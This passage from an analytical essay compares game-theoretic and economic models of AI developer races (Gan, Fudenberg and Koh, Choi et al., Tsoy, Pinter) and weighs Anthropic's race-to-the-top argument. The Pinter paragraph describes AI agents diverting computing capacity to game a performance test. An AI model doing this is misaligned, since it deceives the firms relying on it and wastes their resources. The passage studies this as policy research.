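| Three developers, prize by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, each counting all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
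| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five developers racing | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The third developer adds 22 percentage points of risk, the fourth adds 6, and the fifth adds nothing because every developer is already at the 95 percent ceiling. The research share varies much more than the risk does. Halving research from 50 to 25 percent, for example, delays the finish by only four months, from 18 to 22, because extra compute has diminishing returns and a slower developer reaches the later stages with more compute.

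In these figures, Gan gives each of the N developers 1/N of the industry's hazard, so five developers are no more dangerous than two going at the same speed. This holds even though each newcomer brings its own compute, unlike in the fixed-pool model. The whole increase in the table therefore comes from changes in the developers' behaviour.

That assumption helps isolate the incentive but is an unrealistic description of companies. Gan therefore also tries the opposite rule, in which every developer carries a fixed amount of hazard however many others there are. Each developer then counts the same fraction of its own hazard regardless of how many rivals it has. The hurdle is 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three developers, each becomes slightly more careful because more contestants are competing for the same prize, which makes it worth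 less to each. But with five developers, each puts the same share into research as with two and so adds as much hazard, which makes the total two and a half times as large. Gan finds that overall risk rises with every added developer from one to five, though this is a numerical result for the calibrated cases and not a general theorem.

The common rule in the table sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. That payoff excludes losses to the public, so even the rule's 6 percent risk of disaster is not what society would choose. The rule would also require developers to put almost no compute into capability research for nearly six years. If it could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, with a 47 percent chance of disaster.

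### When one developer holds back

If one of three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent on its own, its two rivals reduce their shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that would occur if all three followed the rule. A developer that limits itself to 10 percent research achieves a similar fraction, 30 percent, of the reduction from a common limit at that level.

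Most of the improvement comes directly from the one developer's near-withdrawal. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their slowing down accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points.

UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the fixed-pool model, in which a firm that convincingly commits to safety causes its competitors to slow down and can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, when N developers start level and one slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer would have without winning it. Gan assumes a prize worth exactly 3 times that amount, which is the threshold for three developers, so a small slowdown causes no reaction. With four or five developers, the threshold rises to 8 or 15, and the same prize would lead rivals to speed up. Larger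 fields may therefore be more dangerous partly because one developer's restraint is less likely to slow the others.

Getting all the developers to promise restraint voluntarily would be just as hard. At the common rule's pace, V is 0.25 percent while each developer's private hurdle is 8.25 percent, so each would gain by speeding up again. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many possible speeds.

### If everyone published everything

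In Gan's model, developers would slow to the common rule's pace without any set limit if they all published every capability finding immediately. They would then all work from a single shared frontier, which would remove both reasons for racing.

A shared frontier would end the contest, because a developer's research would bring everyone's finish forward equally and each would have the same chance of the prize whatever it did. Shared harm would also stop distorting decisions. With N developers on separate frontiers, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but bears only one Nth of the added hazard. On a shared frontier, its research contributes only one Nth of the progress, so it gets one Nth of the benefit and bears one Nth of the hazard. It therefore chooses the same balance between benefit and hazard as the group would (V = r), and average research falls to 0.06 percent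 of compute.

Real publication is much less complete. A company that delays releasing its findings keeps a head start in the meantime, which brings back part of the contest. Research it never publishes gives it a private advantage and a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can also use published findings. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights, but that is different from publishing the research that would let others build the next model.

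There are two further reasons for caution. Gan treats the hazard as misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the model leaves out the possibility of criminals or terrorists using published findings. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever developers do, but actual companies borrow and raise money on the expectation of a lead over their rivals, and might not be able to buy the compute if they had to give that lead away. This would slow them down, but through a different mechanism from the one in the model.

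### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes two inputs, the 75 percent chance of disaster and the 18-month takeoff period, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share for three developers and sets decisiveness at whatever value produces it. Only the rows for two, four and five developers are therefore predictions, and they depend on that fitted value.

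Decisiveness matters about as much as the number of developers. With three developers, halving it lowers the risk to 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent for two developers at the original value. Doubling it pushes research to the ceiling, as adding a fourth developer does. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth in the AI market, so the 0.075 figure can't be checked independently.

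A lower danger level shrinks the benefit of cooperation. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 points instead of 69. The contest also becomes less important relative to shared harm. Below about 11.8 percent, the calibration no longer works, because discounting and shared harm alone would lead developers to exceed 50 percent research even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for AI catastrophe, which is below that limit. But those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure the model needs.

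The most important assumption is probably that AI gets safer with time, because safety knowledge grows at a steady rate throughout the takeoff period, whatever stage capabilities have reached. Without that growth, a month's delay would only prolong the exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. If researchers learn most about safety by studying advanced systems, early delay would be worth less than Gan's figures imply. Gan's general equations allow for this, but the calibration does not.

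Better safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race either. If all developers have to put 25 percent of their compute into safety, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would cut it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

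In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the entire takeoff period, so it can't start carefully and speed up only if a rival does. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a similar limitation, since Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a richer version of the static game by Armstrong and colleagues.

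## When rivals slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees what the other is doing and can react at once, so a firm can slow down on condition that its rival does too. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is and how far apart the firms are in the race. Under some conditions, two firms that care only about profit keep to a safe pace without a regulator.

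### Racing and pacing

With disaster possible only while the leading firm is above the rising safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up.
- Firms that are level with each other and on the threshold move at the threshold's speed. If they are a little above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, the wait would be too long, and they race.
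- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best, knowing that the follower will not slow down until they are level. It may slow down now, later or never.

These speeds depend only on current positions, not on who has broken promises in the past. Game theorists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect.

The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit stands for ten years, firms in the main worked example discount future profits at 30 percent a year. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. The threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms race from the threshold, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 3.2 percentage points a year, giving a 33 percent chance of disaster within five years and 80 percent within ten.

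Fudenberg and Koh summarise that rising danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. It amounts to an average that gives more weight to the early years of the race, because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them. In the example it is 9 percent a year.

Two firms that are level on the threshold are better off if both pace than if both race. If both pace, their profits grow by 5 percent a year (half of 20 minus half of 10) and there is no danger. At a discount rate of 30 percent, that is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year, but the hazard effectively adds 9 percentage points to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or 3.45 years of current profit.

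### Three levels of danger

When both firms speed up, each one's profit growth rises by 5 percentage points, so racing is better for both if the effective hazard is below 5 percent. A firm that speeds up without affecting its rival's speed gains 10 points. So a leader whose rival will race regardless keeps racing until the effective hazard passes 10 percent. In general, if a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and the threshold moves at a fraction g of full speed, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

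| Effective hazard | Better for both firms | A leader whose rival always races | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Races | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Pacing | Races | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing | Slows down | Pacing only |

At 9 percent, the example falls in the middle band, where the two firms could end up safe or ruined depending on what each expects the other to do.

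Pacing is stable there because a firm that speeds up ends up worse off. Suppose firms A and B are pacing on the threshold and A speeds up. B is now behind, so it immediately goes to full speed, and A never gets more than slightly ahead. A's outcome is now worth 3.45 years of profit instead of 4. B's threat to catch up is credible because B loses nothing by carrying it out. Only the leader's position affects the danger, so B adds no risk by racing just behind A, and doing so protects B's profits. If A changes its mind and pauses, B catches up and pauses too.

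A blunter threat also works when firms can remember the past. Both pace until either departs from the pace, then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when each firm earns at least as much when both pace as when both race.

Neither threat can sustain pacing when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. A firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, and pacing offers less than that at low hazards. In the example, an effective hazard of 4 percent a year would count as low for the firms, but the public might well disagree, since the firms' calculation includes none of the public's losses.

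### The size of the lead

If one firm starts on the threshold and the other starts behind, the leader has to slow down and let the follower catch up to reach the safe outcome. In the example, this takes two years for every year of lead, and the leader loses its profit advantage in the process. Fudenberg and Koh work through a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress, and their formulas give the values for longer leads. All values are in years of the leader's current profit.

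| Leader's head start | Slows down, and the follower then paces | Slows down, but the follower races on | Never slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.70 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| 2 years | 3.53 | 3.37 | 3.45 |
| 3 years | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.45 |

A developer with a one-year lead benefits from slowing down if the follower will pace after catching up, but not if it will race on. A 17 percent chance that the follower will pace is enough to make slowing down worthwhile, because the leader can resume racing if the follower doesn't pace, and will have lost little. With a two-year lead, the chance has to be 48 percent, and with a three-year lead, slowing down isn't worthwhile even if the follower is certain to pace.

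A wide gap makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it makes the race safer in the public-information game of Armstrong and colleagues. In that game only the final order matters, so a leader can use its whole advantage to take precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend on the size of the lead every day, so a leader loses income if it gives up its lead. Their model seems closer to the truth for companies that sell AI continuously, although a company that expects one decisive breakthrough might reason as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

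### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because racing adds less growth when the safe pace is fast. In a simpler version of the example, the hazard jumps to 4 percent a year as soon as the leader passes the threshold, and stays there. If the threshold moves at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent, both above the hazard, so the firms race. At 70 percent of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 3 and 6 percent, and pacing becomes possible. At 85 percent, they fall to 1.5 and 3 percent, and racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

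This effect is limited when the hazard rises gradually with distance above the threshold. Faster safety work then also makes racing less dangerous, because the leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly. If the hazard rises gradually enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when the threshold moves at almost full speed.

Reducing the hazard above the threshold has the opposite effect from moving the threshold faster. In the simpler version, with the threshold at half speed, cutting the hazard from 6 to 4 percent a year moves the firms out of the middle band. Two firms that had been pacing at no risk would then race and face a 4 percent risk every year.

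Patience also makes pacing more likely if the danger grows as the race goes on. If the firms in the main example discounted future profits at 20 percent a year instead of 30, the effective hazard would rise from 9 percent to 11.2 percent, above the upper cutoff. It would rise because the firms would give more weight to the later, more dangerous years, even though the race would be no more dangerous. A developer that has to satisfy lenders soon would presumably behave like the less patient firms.

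Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys the model, which is when its rival first learns of it. During the lag, a firm can race unseen. If the threshold moves at half speed and the lag is a year, the firm gains half a year's lead before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead because both firms race from then on. The lag matters only in the middle band. By their formula, pacing survives a lag of up to about five months if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 5.5 percent a year, about ten months at 6 percent, and six years at 9 percent. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag.

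Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. If the firms are patient enough, the middle band has another equilibrium in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid, so an agreement that suits every developer could still be bad for everyone else.

### When a laggard gambles

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower poses no danger however fast it goes, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft about rival states, the state that is behind can cause the disaster and is sometimes more dangerous than the leader.

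Each state in that model gradually learns how a technology works. In every period it can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Extra capability makes a state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely, which would hurt its rival too. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and win. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses (e stands for enmity), and −1 if there is a disaster.

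In a simplified case, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. With enmity written as e, the chance of avoiding a loss raises its expected payoff by 0.3e, and the chance of a disaster, which is worse than a loss, lowers it by 0.1(1 − e). The laggard therefore gambles if enmity is above 0.25. A weaker laggard, with only a 5 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, gambles only if enmity is above 0.67. The risk is therefore greatest from a laggard that hates to lose and has a real chance of winning.

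If that laggard catches up, the shared risk can fall. Once it knows as much as the leader, it can deploy a system that is as capable as before but better understood, with perhaps a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 10. It also has less reason to gamble, because it now has a fair chance of winning if it waits. The leader may become more careful too. A leader facing a reckless laggard sometimes deploys early to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster, and it has less reason to do this once the two are level.

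With moderate enmity or a weak laggard, catching up has the opposite effect. The laggard deploys nothing while it is behind. When it draws level, both states start to deploy, and the risk rises from a low level. If enmity is very low, both states wait for the safe version whether or not the laggard has caught up, so there is no risk.

The other main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a safety improvement can make disaster more likely. A laggard with an enmity of 0.2 and the same 30 percent chance of winning waits when gambling carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, but gambles once that chance is below 7.5 percent. An improvement from 10 to 7 percent therefore raises the danger from zero to 7 percent. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller. A further improvement to 1 percent removes most of that added danger. A laggard with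 an enmity of 0.5 gambles even at 10 percent, so every improvement reduces the danger.

The full model has the same pattern. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. If the chance is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy the better-understood version if they draw level. Improvements that only partly reduce the risk are therefore the most likely to do harm, because they can lead rivals who would otherwise have been careful to deploy their most capable version.

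This is more consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's results than it may seem. In their model, too, a lower hazard above the threshold can start a race, while faster progress in the level of capability that is entirely safe favours pacing. Safety research therefore clearly encourages restraint only when it raises that level, rather than making systems above it slightly more tolerable.

The results apply to companies, with some caveats. A company that comes second usually loses sales, not its security, so enmity between companies is probably lower than between hostile states, though a company that expects second place to bankrupt it could be just as desperate. Many failures also hurt mainly the company whose product failed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same patterns in a version where a disaster harms only the state that caused it. When there are several equilibria, all its results describe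 the least dangerous one, so they show how rivals would behave if they coordinated well.

### More than two developers

With only two firms, the outcome can be either ruin or restraint, so a small number of developers guarantees neither. A third firm might still make a difference. Fudenberg and Koh's game always has two firms, which is partly why changes in the hazard or the gap matter most in it.

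Some of the logic still holds with more than two firms. The threat that every firm will race if any firm breaks the pace works against four rivals as it does against one, provided they can all see one another. Suppose that a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits by 20 percent a year and each rival's lowers them by 2.5 percent. With two firms and the threshold at half speed, the lower cutoff is 8.75 percent. With five firms it is 5 percent, because racing together is less profitable. The upper cutoff stays at 10 percent. By this calculation, extra developers make pacing possible at lower levels of danger, but they don't make racing any less possible.

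A newcomer also does no harm while it is behind. Under the pacing strategy a follower is supposed to race, so the developers at the frontier can keep to their pace until the newcomer catches up. It then has to keep to that pace too. The outcome in this model depends on the number of developers at the frontier, which can be much smaller than the number in the industry.

But five developers will pace at the frontier only if each prefers pacing to racing. The one that sees the least danger, or is the least patient, can start a race on its own. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring to pace, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two developers and 59 percent with five.

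With more rivals, a developer also needs more confidence that each of the others will pace. The leader with a one-year lead needed a 17 percent chance that its single follower would pace. If it has four followers a year behind, and any one of them could spoil the outcome by racing on, it needs a 64 percent chance that each will pace. With a two-year lead, the required chance rises from 48 percent with one follower to 83 percent with four.

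The developers would also all have to agree on where the threshold is. In the model, everyone knows where it is, and development below it carries no risk. Frontier AI has no agreed threshold, and disagreement is more likely among five companies than between two.

Whether rivals slow down together can also depend on whether they can see each other stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a joint stop extends to any number of firms if each sees the others' stops at once. The last firm still going would rather stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first. Anthropic has set similar conditions for a real slowdown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to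 stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

The assumption most likely to fail in a crowded field is that only the leader is dangerous. If systems just behind the frontier are almost as dangerous as those on it, a follower that races to catch up adds to the risk, so it has more to lose by carrying out the threat that kept the leader in check. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that restraint by some firms could then encourage others to race for longer, because each firm that stops makes it a little safer for the rest to continue.

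*Safety Not Guaranteed* lets followers cause disasters, and its main results still hold when the model is extended to three players. When enmity and the laggard's capability are both moderate, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie. The extension doesn't compare three players with two, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suspect that more rivals would raise the risk if all could learn one another's secrets. Two evenly matched rivals may hold back because each has a good chance of winning later with a safe version, and that chance shrinks as others join.

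The earlier gamble shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose all the developers are level, and each can either wait for a safe version or take a gamble that has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster. With two developers, each expects to win half the time by waiting, and gambles only if enmity is above 0.5. With five, each expects to win a fifth of the time by waiting, and gambles if enmity is above 0.31. At an enmity of 0.4, developers would therefore wait if there were two of them but gamble if there were five.

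## When competition favours safety

In the models so far, a rival helps a careful developer most by slowing down too. But a hasty rival can also help, because whoever releases a new kind of system first finds out, largely at its own expense, whether it is safe, and everyone else can learn from the result. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that this can make competing companies wait longer than they would if they planned their releases together. A more familiar argument for competition is that customers may leave a company whose products are unsafe.

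### Letting the rival run the experiment

In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies each have an AI product and two periods in which to sell it. A company that releases its product in the first period learns for certain whether it is safe. If it isn't, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A company that waits can run a private test, which never fails a safe product but catches an unsafe one only some of the time. It also sees how its rival's release went, which is more informative if the two technologies are similar. But it loses a period of sales and some of its later market, because an early entrant with a safe product keeps more than half the customers.

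The comparison is between what the two companies do as competitors and what they would do if they agreed on release dates to maximise their joint profit. In the main analysis, an unsafe product costs its maker as much as a safe one earns in a period. If the chance that a product is unsafe is below 50 percent, both companies release at once, and they would have agreed to do so. Suppose that an early entrant keeps 75 percent of the market. Above 50 percent there are then three regimes:

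- From 50 to 60 percent, competition can cause premature release.
- From 60 to about 73 percent, it can cause too little early release.
- Above 73 percent, nobody releases early, with or without competition.

Within the first two ranges, the distortion appears only at some levels of test accuracy and similarity. The percentages are high because the companies' losses are small. If an unsafe product cost its maker nine times as much as a safe one earns in a period, the first range would begin at 10 percent.

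The formulas give these payoffs for one case in each range, if the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe and a safe product earns 100 per period:

| Payoff to a company | 55% chance unsafe, test catches 95% | 63% chance unsafe, test catches 75% | 80% chance unsafe, test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 17.5 | 5.5 | −20 |
| Both wait and test | 19.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
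| It releases early, rival waits | 23.8 | 1.8 | −45 |
| It waits, rival releases early | 11.3 | 9.3 | 5 |

At 55 percent, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early and earn 17.5. They would have earned 19.8 if both had waited.

At 63 percent the dilemma is reversed, and both companies wait even though both would earn slightly more if both released. If its rival releases early, a company that waits has a 37 percent chance of learning that both products are safe, in which case it takes a quarter of the market. Otherwise it learns that its own product is unsafe and stays out at no cost. Waiting is therefore worth 9.3 on average, against 5.5 for releasing alongside the rival. If the rival waits, releasing alone is worth only 1.8, so waiting is again the better choice. Each company would like the other to release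 first and show whether the products are safe.

"Too little" here means too little for the companies' profits, not necessarily for the public. In the 63 percent case, society is better off with no early release if the total harm from an unsafe product is even slightly greater than the total benefit of a safe one in a single period. Competition then protects the public by preventing an early release that the two companies would have liked to agree on.

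This is the best result for competition in the model, but it depends on the comparison with two companies that coordinate their release dates. A market with only one company is different again, as the chance that an unsafe product reaches customers shows:

| | 55% case | 63% case | 80% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies that agree on release dates | 5% | 63% | 8% |
| Two competing companies | 55% | 28% | 8% |
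| One company with one product | 3% | 16% | 4% |

A single company waits in all three cases because it keeps the whole market while it tests, and it has only one product that a test might wrongly pass. Adding a second developer therefore raises the risk in every column, even the one where competition restrains the two developers. With identical technologies and a test that catches 75 percent of unsafe products, two developers are safer than one only if an early entrant keeps less than about 54 percent of the market and the chance of an unsafe product is around 56 or 57 percent.

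If two companies with identical technologies told each other about failed tests, an unsafe product would have to get past both companies' tests. In the 63 percent case, this would reduce the risk from 28 to 4 percent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues more generally that AI companies should collaborate on safety research, because fierce competition can distort whatever profit motive they have to be careful.

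### What makes premature release more likely

A larger first-mover advantage widens the range in which competition can cause premature release. The range starts at 50 percent. It ends at 55 percent if the early entrant keeps 60 percent of the market, at 60 percent if it keeps 75 percent, and at 64 percent if it keeps 90 percent.

Less obviously, similar technologies make early release more attractive. In the 55 percent case, but now with a perfect test, releasing early without testing costs a company 10 on average in the first period. In return, it may get 75 percent of the market in the second period instead of 50 percent. This matters only if both products are safe, because if one fails, the other company has the market to itself anyway. Both are safe 20 percent of the time if the technologies are unrelated and 45 percent of the time if they are identical, so the expected gain is about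 5 in the first case and 11 in the second. Once the correlation between the two risks passes about 0.8, each company releases early whatever it expects the other to do.

Similarity also means that a company learns more from a rival's release, so in the middle range it generally makes waiting more tempting. Similarity can therefore lead companies to hurry or to wait, depending on how dangerous they think their products are.

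The companies can also be in an assurance game, which has two equilibria. If the chance of an unsafe product in the first case were 58 percent instead of 55, each company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and release early if it expected its rival to release early. Choi and colleagues call the early-release equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. They find that including it greatly expands the conditions in which premature release can happen.

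Frontier AI looks more like the first regime than the second. Choi and colleagues point out that early users supply data for improving a model, that a better model can speed up work on the next one, and that customers who have built an AI agent into their work find it hard to switch. Developers also use similar methods. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

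A more serious problem for the optimistic result is that it assumes a company can survive its rival's failure. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a company that stays out of the market loses nothing when its rival's product fails, and withdrawing the product stops the harm. These assumptions fit a chatbot that gives bad legal advice reasonably well. But if a catastrophe wipes out every developer's profits, as in Gan's model, a company that waited gains nothing from what it learned.

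### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can reward safety directly when accidents cost a company money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents damage a firm's reputation or bring penalties. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

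A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs, sells more and takes customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch, so firms that maximised their joint profit would spend less on safety than competing firms do. But each extra competitor reduces every firm's sales and profits, so a given safety improvement is worth less to each firm.

Tsoy's formulas show the two effects together. Suppose the firms' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the excess accidents that more training could prevent. If the level chosen by two competing firms is 100, the other levels are:

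| Competing firms | Safety level each firm wants | Level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 |

Competing firms always want more safety than an industry acting together would choose, about 1.3 times as much with two firms and 2.6 times as much with ten. This ratio rises even though each firm wants less safety as competitors join, so the ratio alone is a misleading guide to the effect of adding firms.

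The provider can make up the shortfall. Its safety training helps every customer at once, so it has more reason to invest when it has more customers, and with enough of them it may do all the safety work itself. It may still spend too little, because its fees recover only part of the benefit.

These are incentives for companies that *use* AI, and the main model has just one developer, so it supports the case for competition among a developer's customers much more than for competition among developers. Tsoy also considers only lesser accidents that more training data can make rarer, not catastrophic risks.

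*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, presents an economic model that includes a shared disaster. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work, for instance to game a performance test. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. This gives an agent that puts some weight on profit a reason to divert less, so market prices restrain the agents without anyone intending it.

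But higher total diversion across firms also raises the chance of a loss that hits all of them, and each firm takes that chance as given. The prospect of this loss weakens the restraint that prices impose. If a common loss is expected to take 10 percent of profits, useful work is worth 10 percent less to the agent, while its score on the test is worth as much as before. Pinter finds that the economy can settle into either low or high diversion as a result. The model covers agents inside firms, not rival developers, but it shares a weakness with other arguments from market discipline. Prices penalise a firm for the useful work it loses but not for the danger it adds for everyone else.

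### Customers, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, describe three outside incentives for a company to make safe products. Customers pay less for products they believe are unsafe, courts can make a company pay for harm, and regulators can impose penalties. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run AI companies care about the effects of their products.

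Customers can only reward safety they can see. Someone choosing between AI models can tell which one makes up references, but can hardly tell which is more likely to help a terrorist or sabotage its developer's research. Accidents could reveal the difference, but the first serious one might be a catastrophe. Even customers who could see the difference might not pay for it, since most of the victims would be other people. An added competitor therefore pushes developers to improve the safety features that buyers notice and value, but does much less to improve the rest.

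Liability is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause others. Choi and colleagues calculate how much of that harm a company with no competitors should pay for. If customers gain three times as much from a safe product as the company earns, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm, because it receives only a quarter of the total benefit. Paying for all of the harm would make it too cautious. But even with the correct liability, two competitors can still release too early, because each wants to get ahead of the other.

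Courts also can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. Askell and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote, but it seems to me the central weakness of liability as a protection against catastrophe.

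Regulation could fill the gap, but Askell and colleagues doubted that regulators would understand the technology or move fast enough, and noted that AI companies can relocate. They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers together made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. On this account, drug companies compete safely because outsiders set a minimum standard that competition alone didn't produce.

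All three incentives also take time to work. If one developer suddenly moved far ahead of the others, its reward for doing so might depend little on what customers thought of its product, and a court could act only if it could still enforce its judgment.

### The argument for a careful competitor

Anthropic argues that a developer can raise the standards of a whole industry by competing in it. One of the company values in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". The document calls building such systems a collective responsibility and adds, "and the market agrees". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post by the company, describes the race to the top as one in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards".

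Apart from any effect on customers, a careful competitor can show that a safeguard is affordable, which makes it harder for others to refuse it and easier for governments to require it. The best evidence is the spread of frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation. Anthropic had hoped for this sequence, though other companies might have written frameworks anyway under pressure from governments, and a published framework doesn't guarantee careful conduct.

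Anthropic also argues, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that a careful developer does harm by dropping out. It warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

The policy puts part of the race to the top in writing. One commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall standard, and delay its own work if necessary. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work.

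The first of these commitments gets weaker as the number of developers grows, because it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors have strong protections. The second gets stronger, because any competitor might develop a better safeguard. More competitors therefore make Anthropic more likely to copy an easy improvement and less likely to have to accept a significant delay.

*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a reply to Anthropic's argument, accepts that competition leads to some safety improvements. When models are unreliable, customers get upset and companies hurry to fix the problem. Once one company finds a fix, its rivals face pressure to do the same. Customers notice these faults, but they don't reward a safeguard against a rare catastrophe until the catastrophe happens, and in the meantime the safeguard may annoy them by blocking harmless requests.

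Others object that even a careful developer adds to competitive pressure. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the company's account of its strategy, granted that the company needed money and partners but thought the likely result was a faster race. In Gan's model, a fourth developer identical to the first three raises the risk of disaster, so a careful newcomer would have to improve the others' conduct enough to offset the pressure it adds. The case for a careful newcomer is much stronger if it replaces a careless developer that would otherwise have had the same chips, researchers and customers.

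The careful company may also weaken its own commitments, and if other companies imitate its policies, they can imitate that change too. In 2023 Anthropic said it would delay AI development that might be dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reported. The current policy says that Anthropic would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, which is a weaker promise than the one it made in 2023. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

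### The case against a single developer

If rivalry causes haste, a single developer might be safest, and Askell and colleagues give some support to this idea. A company guaranteed to be first has no reason to give up safety for speed, so it will invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators reward it.

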